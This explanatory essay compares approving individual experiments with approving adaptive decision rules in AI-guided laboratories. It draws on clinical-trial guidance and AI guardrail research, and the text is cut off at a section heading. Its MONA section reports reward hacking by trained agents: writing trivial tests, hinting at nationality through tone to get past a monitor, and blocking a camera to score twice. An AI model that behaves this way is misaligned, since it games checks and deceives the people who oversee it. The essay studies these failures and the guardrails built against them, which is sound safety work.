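# Approving an adaptive experimental policy versus approving individual experiments

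## What a reviewer can be asked to approve

In an AI-guided laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots or other instruments carry them out, and the results determine what the software chooses next. Chemists and materials scientists usually call this a self-driving laboratory. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses that name only when the system itself chooses and interprets the experiments, so a robot that works through a human's list does not count. He traces the design to Eve, a drug-screening robot that its builders described in 2015. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots now mix, bake and x-ray powders overnight while an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. A graduate student gets an alert if a rack jams, according to Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. One run, from which Snapp and Brown (2023)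 drew their advice in *Driving school for self-driving labs*, lasted two years and passed 25,000 experiments.

A safety officer, head of department, funder or ethics committee usually has to approve laboratory work before it starts. When software picks the experiments, the reviewer can either approve each experiment once the earlier results are known (individual approval) or approve the rule that will pick the experiments, before the results that will guide it exist (policy approval). Drug regulators have faced a version of this choice for longer than laboratories have, in adaptive clinical trials, which change as patient data come in.

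### A search over 15 temperatures

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the highest of a heater's 15 settings at which a reaction works. The chemists know that if the reaction works at one setting, it works at all lower ones. There are 16 possible answers, because the reaction may not work at any setting.

One run at one setting is an experiment, and its result is "works" or "fails". A campaign is a series of experiments towards one objective, in which later experiments may depend on earlier results. The history is the list of experiments run so far, with their results: for example, works at 8, fails at 12. An adaptive policy, or decision rule, takes any history and returns the next experiment, or stops the campaign. Writing $x_t$ for experiment number $t$ and $y_t$ for its result,

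$$h_t = ((x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_t,y_t)), \qquad \pi(h_t) = x_{t+1} \ \text{or stop}.$$

The trajectory is the sequence of experiments and results that a campaign actually produces. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) defines a policy in nearly the same way and adds the sensible condition that a policy that covers a history must also cover every shorter history contained in it. A policy therefore can't cover the third step of a campaign without covering the first two.

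The natural policy for the temperature search is bisection, which means always testing the middle one of the settings still in doubt. Its decision tree looks like this.

```
Experiment 1                              8
Experiment 2              4                               12
Experiment 3      2               6               10              14
Experiment 4  1       3       5       7       9       11      13      15
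```

From each number, the path goes left if the reaction fails at that setting and right if it works. If a reaction's true limit is setting 10, the laboratory tests 8 (works), 12 (fails), 10 (works) and 11 (fails). Four yes-or-no results make 2⁴ = 16 patterns, one for each possible answer, so bisection always takes exactly 4 experiments and no rule can guarantee the answer with fewer.

The tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 nodes, and each node tests a different setting. The reachable set of a rule is every experiment it could select under some possible sequence of results. For bisection, that is all 15 settings. It includes setting 15, the hottest, though the rule selects it only if the reaction has already worked at 8, 12 and 14.

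How likely any one path is depends on more than the rule. *MD-BED* (2026), a paper in Bayesian experimental design (the branch of statistics that picks experiments by how useful it expects their data to be), writes the probability of a trajectory of $T$ experiments as a product over its steps:

$$p(h_T \mid \theta, \pi) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(x_t \mid h_{t-1})\; p(y_t \mid \theta, x_t, h_{t-1}).$$

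Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts, in this case the reaction's true limit. The $\pi$ factor is the probability that the rule picks experiment $x_t$ after that history, which for bisection is always 0 or 1. The other factor comes from a world model, which assigns probabilities to the results of experiments not yet run. A reviewer who approves a rule fixes only the $\pi$ factor, because approving a world model, even one the reviewer believes, does not make it true.

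### One experiment, a list, a rule or a set of limits

The laboratory could put four different things in front of its reviewer.

| What the reviewer approves | In the temperature search | Experiments accepted in advance | Experiments run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment at a time | "Run setting 8", then "run setting 12", and so on | 1 per request | 4, under bisection |
| A fixed list | Settings 1 to 15 | 15 | 15 |
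| A decision rule | Bisection | 15 | 4 |
| Limits | Any setting from 1 to 15, at most 4 experiments | 15 | Up to 4 |

Under individual approval, the reviewer sees only the experiments that the campaign reaches. For the reaction with its limit at 10, the reviewer judges setting 12 knowing that 8 worked, then setting 10 knowing that 12 failed, and never has to judge setting 15. People still oversee the work about this closely in Google's prototype wet laboratory, where researchers review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot, according to a Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*.

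A fixed list is the easiest thing to review and, in this example, the most wasteful to run, because it needs all 15 settings to guarantee the answer. If the list leaves out setting 11, a reaction with its limit at 10 and one with its limit at 11 give identical results at every setting on the list, so the laboratory cannot tell them apart. Omitting any other setting creates the same problem. A list of 4 settings can produce only 5 patterns of results, so if all 16 answers are equally likely, the laboratory has a 5 in 16 chance of identifying the right one. Bisection also uses 4 experiments but identifies the right answer every time, which is 3.2 times as often. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009) uses the term "adaptivity gap" for the upper bound on such ratios between the best adaptive and the best non-adaptive policy. The paper also notes, in favor of lists, that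 they are usually simpler to carry out and that results sometimes do not arrive in a form that could guide later experiments.

Approving the bisection rule means accepting 15 possible experiments, of which 4 will run. The full list covers the same 15 settings, so a reviewer who objects to setting 15 has the same reason to object to the rule as to the list. But the rule also fixes the order of the experiments and the conditions under which each one runs. It allows only 8 sequences of settings, since the first three results determine which four experiments run.

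Approving limits on materials, methods, ranges and budget fixes much less, because the laboratory may freely choose the next experiment within them. "Any setting from 1 to 15, at most 4 experiments" permits 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 = 32,760 sequences of four different settings, including one that begins at setting 15 with no evidence that the reaction survives at 14. In effect, the reviewer has approved every rule for choosing experiments that stays within the limits. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a Toronto laboratory where a researcher approves a campaign's limits once and a language-model agent then picks the measurements.

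### Rules to read and rules to test

Bisection can be described in one sentence, and a reviewer can tell from that sentence what it would do after any sequence of results. Most rules used in working laboratories can't be described so briefly or predicted so easily.

Many self-driving laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, which Snapp and Brown describe as a two-step process. The software first fits a surrogate model, a statistical approximation of how the measured property depends on the settings, to the available data. It then computes an acquisition function, which scores how much the laboratory could gain from an experiment at each combination of settings, and generally runs the experiment with the highest score. One common score is the predicted value plus $\lambda$ times a measure of the uncertainty, where a larger $\lambda$ favours unexplored regions. A reviewer who has read all of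 this, including the value of $\lambda$, still cannot tell which temperature the software would choose after six particular results unless someone runs the code on those results.

In *TestBED* (2026), Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues call a policy of this sort implicit, because the software works out each choice only when the laboratory needs it. They contrast it with an explicit policy, typically a neural network that researchers train before the experiment and that maps any history directly to the next design. They report that explicit policies have recently become the norm in their field. These networks choose almost instantly and often do better than the older method because they learn to plan several steps ahead. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) explains that researchers use a network because nobody can compute a table with an entry for every history when results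 vary continuously.

A reviewer learns little from reading the policy, because it is a large array of numbers. It can also change considerably with details that no safety reviewer would recognise as part of an experimental plan. For example, Kerrigan and colleagues found that some earlier methods improved substantially once the network received a time embedding, an input that encodes how far along the campaign is.

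With a language-model agent, the rule consists of the model, its instructions and its tools. The instructions are in plain English, but a reviewer who reads them has read only part of the rule and may not be able to predict what the agent will do. Liu and colleagues found an example by running their agent on stored measurements from a 28-well plate under different budgets. With tight budgets, the agent chose informative wells and typically measured the best one at about its seventh injection. With a budget of 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at its 21st. They ran the 28-injection case only once, so the agent may not behave this way consistently.

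So for trained rules the reviewer must rely on tests. The usual test is to simulate many campaigns and record the rule's operating characteristics, meaning how it behaves on average and at its extremes. Drug regulators already ask for such figures. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a joint draft by regulators and companies from several regions, calls on sponsors to compare candidate designs by their power (the chance of detecting a real effect), their expected sample size and the reliability of their adaptation decisions.

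In the temperature search, only 15 histories call for a decision, so a reviewer could feed every one to a frozen network and check the answers. But with ten distinguishable results per experiment and ten experiments, there are 1,111,111,111 such histories, and a reviewer can test only a sample. That sample also depends on the world model that generates the simulated results. The test covers only the version tested. If the laboratory swaps the language model for a newer one or edits its instructions, it has a new rule, even if the approved document has not changed.

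### Planned adaptation and ad hoc change

A campaign that changes direction may be following its approved rule or departing from it, and people often call both "adaptive". Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*, encountered this confusion among some trialists at a workshop with 113 participants in Cambridge. They propose definitions that separate the two. An adaptive design element is a prespecified change to some aspect of a trial, driven by the trial's own data and paired with a prespecified analysis. A fixed design element stays as the designers set it. An ad hoc alteration is an unplanned change without that framework, and an oversight committee typically has to judge it when it arises.

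In the temperature search, moving to setting 12 because the reaction worked at 8 is a prespecified adaptation. If the reaction works at 15 and the chemists fit a hotter heater so they can try a setting 16, they are making an ad hoc change. Repeating setting 8 because the first result looked odd may be harmless, but it is also an ad hoc change because the bisection rule has no step for handling odd results.

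The FDA draft takes the same position. It defines adaptive designs by their "prospectively planned" modifications and excludes, for example, a protocol amendment that a monitoring committee proposes after unexpected interim results. But it does not treat the planned rule as binding in every case. Sponsors must always describe the rule they anticipate using, and the draft generally recommends statistical methods that stay valid if the decision-makers depart from it. Its example is a trial that plans to choose between two doses on efficacy alone, then finds similar efficacy at both doses and an unexpected safety problem at the higher one. In such a trial, the regulator reviews a rule plus some human discretion at a known moment. The comparison with trials is weaker for a laboratory that runs overnight, because it may have no human present at that moment.

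The comparison with clinical trials is also weaker for analysis. Baas and colleagues require a prespecified analysis because a confirmatory trial has to support a claim about a treatment, and an unplanned change can bias the result. A laboratory that thinks setting 10 is the limit can often check by running settings 10 and 11 again. The part of their definition that seems to carry over best is the requirement that people be able to scrutinise the plan and its safeguards before the work begins.

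Current laboratory practice is hard to reconcile with that demand. Snapp and Brown advise operators to keep revisiting a running campaign's settings, such as the parameter range, the success metric and the acquisition function, and they adjusted many settings during their own two-year campaign. This is probably good advice for finding better materials. But under the definitions above, each adjustment is ad hoc unless the plan contained a rule for it, and after such adjustments the campaign is no longer running the policy the reviewer approved.

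Language-model agents make it harder to tell ad hoc changes from those an approved policy allows. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes agents that ran measurements on quantum spins in diamond. A first experiment agreed with the theory, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal was drifting. The agents treated the result as inconclusive and revised the measurement protocol, without relaxing the criteria for accepting a result. This looks like sound science, but whether the revision was ad hoc depends on what the reviewer had approved. If the reviewer had approved the agents themselves, the revision was just what the approved policy produced given the earlier results, and by the same reasoning nothing the agents did could be ad hoc. If the approval covered a written protocol with no provision for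 drift, the revision was an unplanned change and needed another review. Holding agents to the written protocol seems closer to what Baas and colleagues want, because a reviewer can examine a protocol in advance but not every revision an agent might make.

### Where the views divide

Some people would have the reviewer approve each experiment, some the decision rule, and some only the limits. Three questions separate them.

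A reviewer can easily foresee where bisection over 15 settings might lead, because the tree of possible experiments fits on a page. This is harder with a larger or trained rule. Approving such a rule in advance is a judgement about the experiments if reviewers can form a fair picture of where it will lead, but otherwise it is closer to a judgement about the people who built it.

A reviewer who approves only the rule can miss some risks. An experiment that looks acceptable as one of 15 nodes may look different alongside three actual results, and some hazards may come from the order or accumulation of experiments that are each harmless alone.

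A checkpoint is a point at which a campaign needs a reviewer's approval to continue. Individual approval requires a checkpoint before every experiment, while pure policy approval requires none after the campaign starts. Most workable proposals fall between the two and must specify whether a date, a number of experiments or a surprising result triggers a checkpoint.

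## The case for approving each experiment

Approving experiments one at a time is a narrower task than approving a rule. In the temperature search, the reviewer only has to predict what will happen at the next setting, and doesn't have to consider setting 15 unless the campaign reaches it.

Decision theory offers a simple argument for waiting. After a success at setting 8, a reviewer can still make any decision about setting 12 that they would have made in advance. They can also respond to things the rule doesn't cover, such as a discoloured residue. So if reviews took no time or effort and the reviewer's standards never shifted, individual approval could not do worse than policy approval. In practice, reviews take time, and case-by-case discretion can bias a study's statistics. Waiting also helps only if the earlier results arrive before the next decision. They did not in the TGN1412 drug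 trial of 2006, because staff dosed volunteers only minutes apart.

The argument is most persuasive when nobody can interpret the rule that selects experiments. A reviewer who can't predict what a neural network or language-model agent will select can still judge the experiment it has selected. The reviewer's task stays the same even if the laboratory replaces the model halfway through the campaign.

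### Checking each action by machine

People can't review every experiment in a laboratory that runs all night, so researchers have tried to give the job to software. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a version for AI agents that operate computers. Before each action, a language model receives the user's original instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action. It allows the action or blocks it as either unrelated or unsafe. If the action is blocked, the agent gets a short explanation and proposes a different action from the same state.

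A check of this kind is only as good as the model's judgement. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024; published at UAI 2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues looked for a check with a mathematical guarantee. The difficulty is that nobody knows the true probability that an action will cause harm. They compare this to a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data, where one unknown member is right. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. The committee's highest harm estimate can't be below the true probability, but relying on it lets even the least credible theory veto an action. Their method restricts the veto to theories that remain plausible given the data.

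The software starts with a list of theories and a prior probability $P(i)$ for each theory $i$. Each theory is a world model, so it assigns a probability $P_i(h_t)$ to the history so far. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the theory's probability in light of that history:

$$P(i \mid h_t) = \frac{P(i)\,P_i(h_t)}{\sum_j P(j)\,P_j(h_t)}.$$

Next, the software ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. With a smaller $\alpha$, more theories count as plausible. Finally, the software finds the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives for the proposed experiment, and rejects the experiment if this probability exceeds a threshold $C$.

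Suppose a laboratory has four theories about how a new mixture behaves when heated, and sets $\alpha$ at 0.1 and $C$ at 0.1.

| Theory | Posterior | Posterior needed to count as plausible | Plausible? | Chance that the next run bursts the vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.060 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.085 | Yes | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.095 | Yes | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.100 | No | 0.90 |

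The highest plausible figure is 0.30, so the software rejects the run. A reviewer who averaged over all four theories, weighted by their posteriors, would get 0.086 and accept it. The result depends heavily on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, only the first two theories are plausible, so the highest figure is 0.02 and the run goes ahead. At $\alpha = 0.04$, the fourth theory also counts as plausible, and the highest figure rises to 0.90.

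The guarantee is Proposition 4.5 in the paper. Let $i^*$ be the true theory and $\delta$ the probability of failure that the laboratory will tolerate. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the following holds at every step and for every experiment $x$ that anyone might propose:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, i^*, h_t) \;\le\; \max_{i \,\in\, \text{plausible set}} P(\text{harm} \mid x, i, h_t).$$

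The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior does not rise on average as results come in. Ville's inequality then implies that the posterior has at most a probability $\delta$ of ever falling below $\delta$ times its starting value. If $\alpha$ is smaller than that threshold, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true theory always stays in the plausible set, and the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

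This suits an adaptive campaign because the proposition does not require independent results from a fixed distribution. Proposition 3.3, an easier result in the same paper, does require them, so it does not apply to a campaign in which each experiment depends on the last. But both propositions assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. That may be reasonable for a well-studied reaction, but for new chemistry it means assuming that somebody has already thought of the hazard.

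The method also depends on accurate records of harm. If a gas detector fails, a leak can go unrecorded, and the data will favour a theory that predicts only the records. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough $\alpha$, the theories of real harm and recorded harm will very probably both remain plausible for as long as the detector works. The software could therefore refuse the first attempt to tamper with the detector, if the true theory treats tampering as harm.

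### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these checks, which they call guardrails, on a simulated slot machine with 10 arms. Each arm has a known list of 10 features, each 0 or 1. A hidden list of 10 zeros and ones determines which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely, updates those probabilities after every pull, and tends to choose arms with high expected rewards.

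The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit, which the researchers set at roughly the average reward expected from the best arm. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous, which the researchers intended to represent cases where profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes (a "death") or the guardrail rejects every arm.

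The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails at several values of the threshold $C$. The first followed Proposition 4.5. The second followed Proposition 3.3, although the proposition's assumptions did not hold. The third used the posterior average, and the fourth used the true harm probabilities, which a real guardrail would not have.

With a low enough threshold, the agent almost never died under the cheating guardrail and never died under the posterior average. At higher thresholds, the agent died often under the posterior average and generally earned less reward than under the cheating guardrail. The Proposition 4.5 guardrail depended heavily on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and the agent earned more reward but died often. At $C = 0.1$, the deaths came early enough to start reducing the reward too. With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail rejected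 almost everything, so deaths and rewards were both low. In between, it performed slightly better or slightly worse than the posterior average. The Proposition 3.3 guardrail was about as cautious as the Proposition 4.5 guardrail with a low $\alpha$.

In these results, the agent can hardly do anything at the settings of $\alpha$ that carry a guarantee. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the true one has a prior of about 0.001, and Proposition 4.5 gives no guarantee unless $\alpha$ is below that. A laboratory that wanted 95% confidence would need $\alpha$ below 0.00005. At the first pull, all 1,024 theories would then count as plausible, and the guardrail would evaluate each arm using the most pessimistic one.

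A further test measured how often the guardrail overestimated harm. With a large $\alpha$, it did so much more often than the proposition requires, but the overestimates came from the safer arms, where they matter least. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, it usually underestimated the harm.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems, along with the amount of computation needed to estimate posteriors and the risk that an agent learns to exploit errors in the harm estimates. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is fairly hopeful about the computing problem, because more computing power brings the estimates closer to the true posteriors even without more data. More computing power would not help if the true theory was not among those considered.

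### LawZero's work in 2026

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is building Scientist AI, a system that predicts events and has no goals of its own. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that its first use will be to estimate the risk of other AI systems' actions and block those above a threshold, and that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

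Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) made the formal case in July in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which describes a check on the system's own answers. Before releasing an answer, the software estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without its release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) by a set amount. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The system privately estimates a 55% chance that it would, estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, and returns "noprediction".

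The main theorem in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) is that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous despite this check. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, multiplied by the most that training could increase such a share. Neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. The theorem also covers only predictors with hidden goals. The paper excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agentic systems built on the predictor. Honest mistakes are probably a chemistry laboratory's main worry, so the theorem gives a safety officer little direct help.

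The method also assumes that withholding approval is the cautious option, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. In a laboratory, a reaction that needs cooling may become more dangerous while the cooling awaits approval. A reviewer who judges only proposed actions also can't object when nobody proposes a necessary one, such as venting a vessel. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) finds this gap in current guard models, which mostly check whether an agent is doing something forbidden, not whether it has failed to meet an obligation.

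### Approving steps during training

Step-by-step approval can also shape what an agent learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and training strengthens whatever leads to high rewards. Sometimes the agent learns to score well in a way its designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses hacks that take several steps, at least two of which are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the high score. A person reviewing the steps may find nothing wrong with any of them.

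Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits an early step with the rewards that later steps collect. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that credit. In state $s$, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. Training gives it no incentive to influence later states or rewards, though it still has an incentive to make the current step look good.

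The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests that were easy to pass. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

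In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. Both agents avoided the penalty, but the ordinary agent conveyed the nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances more doubtfully. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

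The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera first can push in two boxes and score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box.

The protection depends on how the overseer judges each action. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried approving each summary according to the result a separate, frozen decision-making model achieved with it. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in a way that influenced the frozen model, and the hack returned. This suggests that laboratory reviewers should judge a proposed experiment on the reasons for running it, not on a simulation of the campaign's eventual score. They can still use results from earlier experiments as evidence.

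*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up, tested MONA with a trained model as the overseer. In the original project's released data, neural-network agents hacked 91.5% of the time under ordinary training. Under MONA with a perfect overseer, they hacked 0.0% of the time and showed the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath's best trained overseer also produced no hacking, but the agent showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that trained overseers are safe, because Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack.

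Heath proposes automated science as a setting for future tests. A system rewarded for publishable findings could learn to collect data selectively and stop when the results look publishable. An overseer who approves experiments because they produce significant results would encourage this. But an overseer who checks only whether experiments follow a registered plan might prevent discoveries.

MONA's overseer has a harder job than the reviewer at the start of this section, who only had to predict what one experiment would do. The overseer has to estimate how useful a step will be later, which requires some idea of where the campaign is going. The agent also will not learn good strategies that no overseer can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues cite "Move 37", the winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems.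 They also warn that it does not prevent hacks that fit within a single step, so the steps must be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

### Small risks add up

Even when the risk of each experiment is limited, the risk over a whole campaign can be high. If every experiment has a harm probability $p$, given that nothing has gone wrong so far, the chance of at least one harm in $n$ experiments is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.1$ and 25 experiments, this is $1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 0.93$. Bengio and colleagues give this calculation in a footnote to explain why even their cheating guardrail, which used the true probabilities, allowed many deaths at a threshold of 0.1. Better estimates would not have helped, because the true risk of each pull it allowed was already within the limit.

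| Harm probability per experiment | 25 experiments | 100 experiments | 1,000 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A campaign of 25,000 experiments, like Snapp and Brown's, could keep its total risk of harm under 5% only if the average experiment's chance of causing harm were below about 2 in a million. No reviewer can tell a 2 in a million chance from a 20 in a million chance by looking at a single request.

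The usual reply is to give the whole campaign a risk budget. If the reviewer accepts a 5% chance of harm over 25 experiments, an equal split allows each experiment 0.2%, for a total of $1 - 0.998^{25} \approx 4.9\%$. Deducting each experiment's risk from the budget as the campaign proceeds is more flexible. Twenty routine runs at 0.05% each use 1 percentage point. One risky but informative run at 3% brings the total to 4 points, which leaves 0.25% for each of the last four runs. The chance of harm is again about 4.9%. The equal split would have blocked the 3% run. A flat limit of 3% per experiment would have allowed it, but the total risk could then have reached 53%.

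Proposition 4.5 works well with such an account because it covers every step at once. If a laboratory counts each experiment at its highest plausible harm estimate, stops before the sum exceeds 5% and sets $\delta$ at 1%, the total probability of harm is at most 6%. But overestimates also use up the budget. If the true risk is 0.1% per experiment and the highest plausible estimate is 1%, the campaign must stop after 5 experiments, even though the true risks would have allowed 50.

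LawZero's system has the same problem. If each of 25 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the increases add up, a 1% risk becomes about 11%. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment. They say someone must check or assume that the honest predictor stays within this limit when its answers are checked one by one. They suggest dividing the limit among the answers in advance or keeping a running account, but leave the details to future work.

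A budget limits how much risk can add up across experiments, but it partly weakens the original argument. The reviewer no longer judges each experiment purely on its own consequences, because whether a 3% risk is acceptable now depends on how many experiments are still to come and how much of the budget they will need. The reviewer also approved the rule to stop at 5% before seeing the results. Still, using a budget takes much less foresight than predicting which experiments a policy will select.

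### Steps that are dangerous only together

A budget does not help much when the individual risks are close to zero and the danger comes from the combination. Two waste liquids may each be harmless until someone pours them into the same drum. Several routine measurements may together provide knowledge that the reviewer would not have let the laboratory seek in a single project.

A reviewer who has the full history can catch some of these cases. When the second waste liquid comes up for approval, the reviewer can see from the record that the first is already in the drum, and can refuse or ask for another drum. A reviewer who had approved both experiments on a list might never have connected them. But this works only if whoever decides can see the history. The guardrail in *OSGuard* evaluates an action from the instruction and the current screen, so it can miss anything from earlier steps that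 the screen does not show. Splitting a campaign between two committees has much the same effect.

Even with a complete history, a reviewer may recognize the danger too late. If the hazard is knowledge, the laboratory still has all its earlier results when the reviewer refuses the final measurement, and someone else may be able to supply the missing one. To stop the sequence earlier, the reviewer has to ask how running the proposed experiment changes the chance of harm at any later point in the campaign. That depends on which experiments the software will choose next, so the reviewer needs to know something about the rule it uses to choose them.

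## The case for approving the decision rule in advance

If reviewers must understand the software's rule to judge its next experiment, they could review the rule itself. Every campaign follows some rule, even if nobody has written it down.

### The rule nobody wrote down

Suppose the software in the temperature search chooses settings by bisection and a reviewer must approve each experiment. The reviewer dislikes large jumps, so they refuse any setting more than 4 above the highest one known to work, counting an unheated vessel as 0. After each refusal, the software proposes the next setting down. The campaign therefore starts at setting 4 instead of 8.

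Write $\rho(h,x)=1$ if the reviewer would accept experiment $x$ after history $h$. Together, the software and the reviewer follow the policy

$$\pi_\rho(h) = \text{the first } x \text{ in the software's order of preference with } \rho(h,x)=1.$$

This is an adaptive policy like any other, and its behaviour is easy to compare with plain bisection.

| | Bisection | Bisection with this reviewer |
|---|---|---|
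| Experiments if the true limit is 0 to 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Experiments if the true limit is 4 to 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Experiments if the true limit is 8 to 15 | 4 | 5 |
| Average if all 16 answers are equally likely | 4 | 4.25 |
| Furthest a test can go above the true limit | 8 settings | 4 settings |

Many laboratories would accept an extra quarter of an experiment to halve the worst overshoot. But nobody made that choice here, because nobody saw the comparison. A real reviewer is also less consistent than this one. They might allow a jump of 6 after a run of successes, while a deputy might allow only 3. The campaign's rule then depends on who is on duty, so nobody can work out its operating characteristics.

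Baas and colleagues point out that when a fixed clinical trial has no rule for responding to results, its monitoring committee must make ad hoc judgements about efficacy and about the balance of burden and benefit. The trial is then adaptive in practice, but its decision rule is unwritten. They add that without a written stopping rule, a committee may stop the trial too late and bias the result.

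This weakens the earlier argument that waiting can't hurt, which depends on the reviewer's standards never shifting. Unwritten rules may still be good ones, since a reviewer who notices a discoloured residue is using information that a written rule would probably have left out.

### What adaptivity is worth

A laboratory could avoid unwritten rules by having the reviewer approve a fixed list. The adaptivity gap measures what that would cost. If $V$ is the expected value of a campaign's results, then for a given budget

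$$\text{adaptivity gap} = \frac{V(\text{best adaptive policy})}{V(\text{best fixed list})}.$$

For example, a laboratory has time to test two of three coatings and will keep the better one. Coating A is worth 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Coating B is certain to be worth 1. Coating C is worth 3 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. Any two coatings chosen in advance give an expected value of 1.5. The best adaptive policy tests A first. If A succeeds, the laboratory tests C, for an expected value of 2.25. If A fails, it tests B and gets 1. The policy's expected value is therefore 1.625, and the gap is 1.625/1.5, or about 1.08.

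Mathematicians have proved limits on the gap for whole classes of problems. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* covers problems like the coatings, where results are independent and each extra experiment adds less the more the laboratory has already done. For these problems, the gap can't exceed $e/(e-1)$, or about 1.58. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák studied the stochastic knapsack, in which each item has a known value but its size is unknown until it goes in. This resembles a laboratory with a fixed number of hours and experiments of uncertain length. They proved that the best adaptive policy achieves at most four times the value of the best fixed order.

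The temperature search has a gap of 3.2 and satisfies neither condition of the 1.58 bound. Its results are not independent, because a success at 8 guarantees a success at 7, and the last experiment can be worth more than the earlier ones because it settles the answer. The gap also grows without limit as the number of settings and experiments increases. With $2^k-1$ settings, bisection always finds the answer in $k$ experiments, while a list of $k$ settings fixed in advance can produce only $k+1$ patterns of results. The gap is therefore $2^k/(k+1)$, or about 93 when $k=10$.

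These figures are evidence against fixed lists but not against individual approval, which is also adaptive. However, at ten minutes per review, approving Snapp and Brown's 25,000 experiments individually would have taken one person about two years of full-time work. A busy reviewer would probably approve experiments in batches, and each batch is a short fixed list. Larger batches require fewer reviews but waste more experiments. In the temperature search, approving two settings at a time cuts reviews from 4 to 3 but can raise the number of experiments to 5.

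A decision rule written in advance can let a clinical trial end early. FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) describes PARADIGM-HF, a heart-failure trial whose designers planned interim analyses after one-third, one-half and two-thirds of the expected deaths and hospital admissions. The new drug crossed the boundary for compelling superiority at the third analysis, so the trial ended. The interim analyses had reduced the trial's expected size while leaving its chance of success about the same. But FDA also notes that an adaptive trial may have a larger maximum size than a fixed one and usually takes longer to plan.

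### Five looks at the same data

Besides speed, another reason to fix the rule first is that discretion after seeing the data can make false discoveries more likely, even when each decision looks reasonable.

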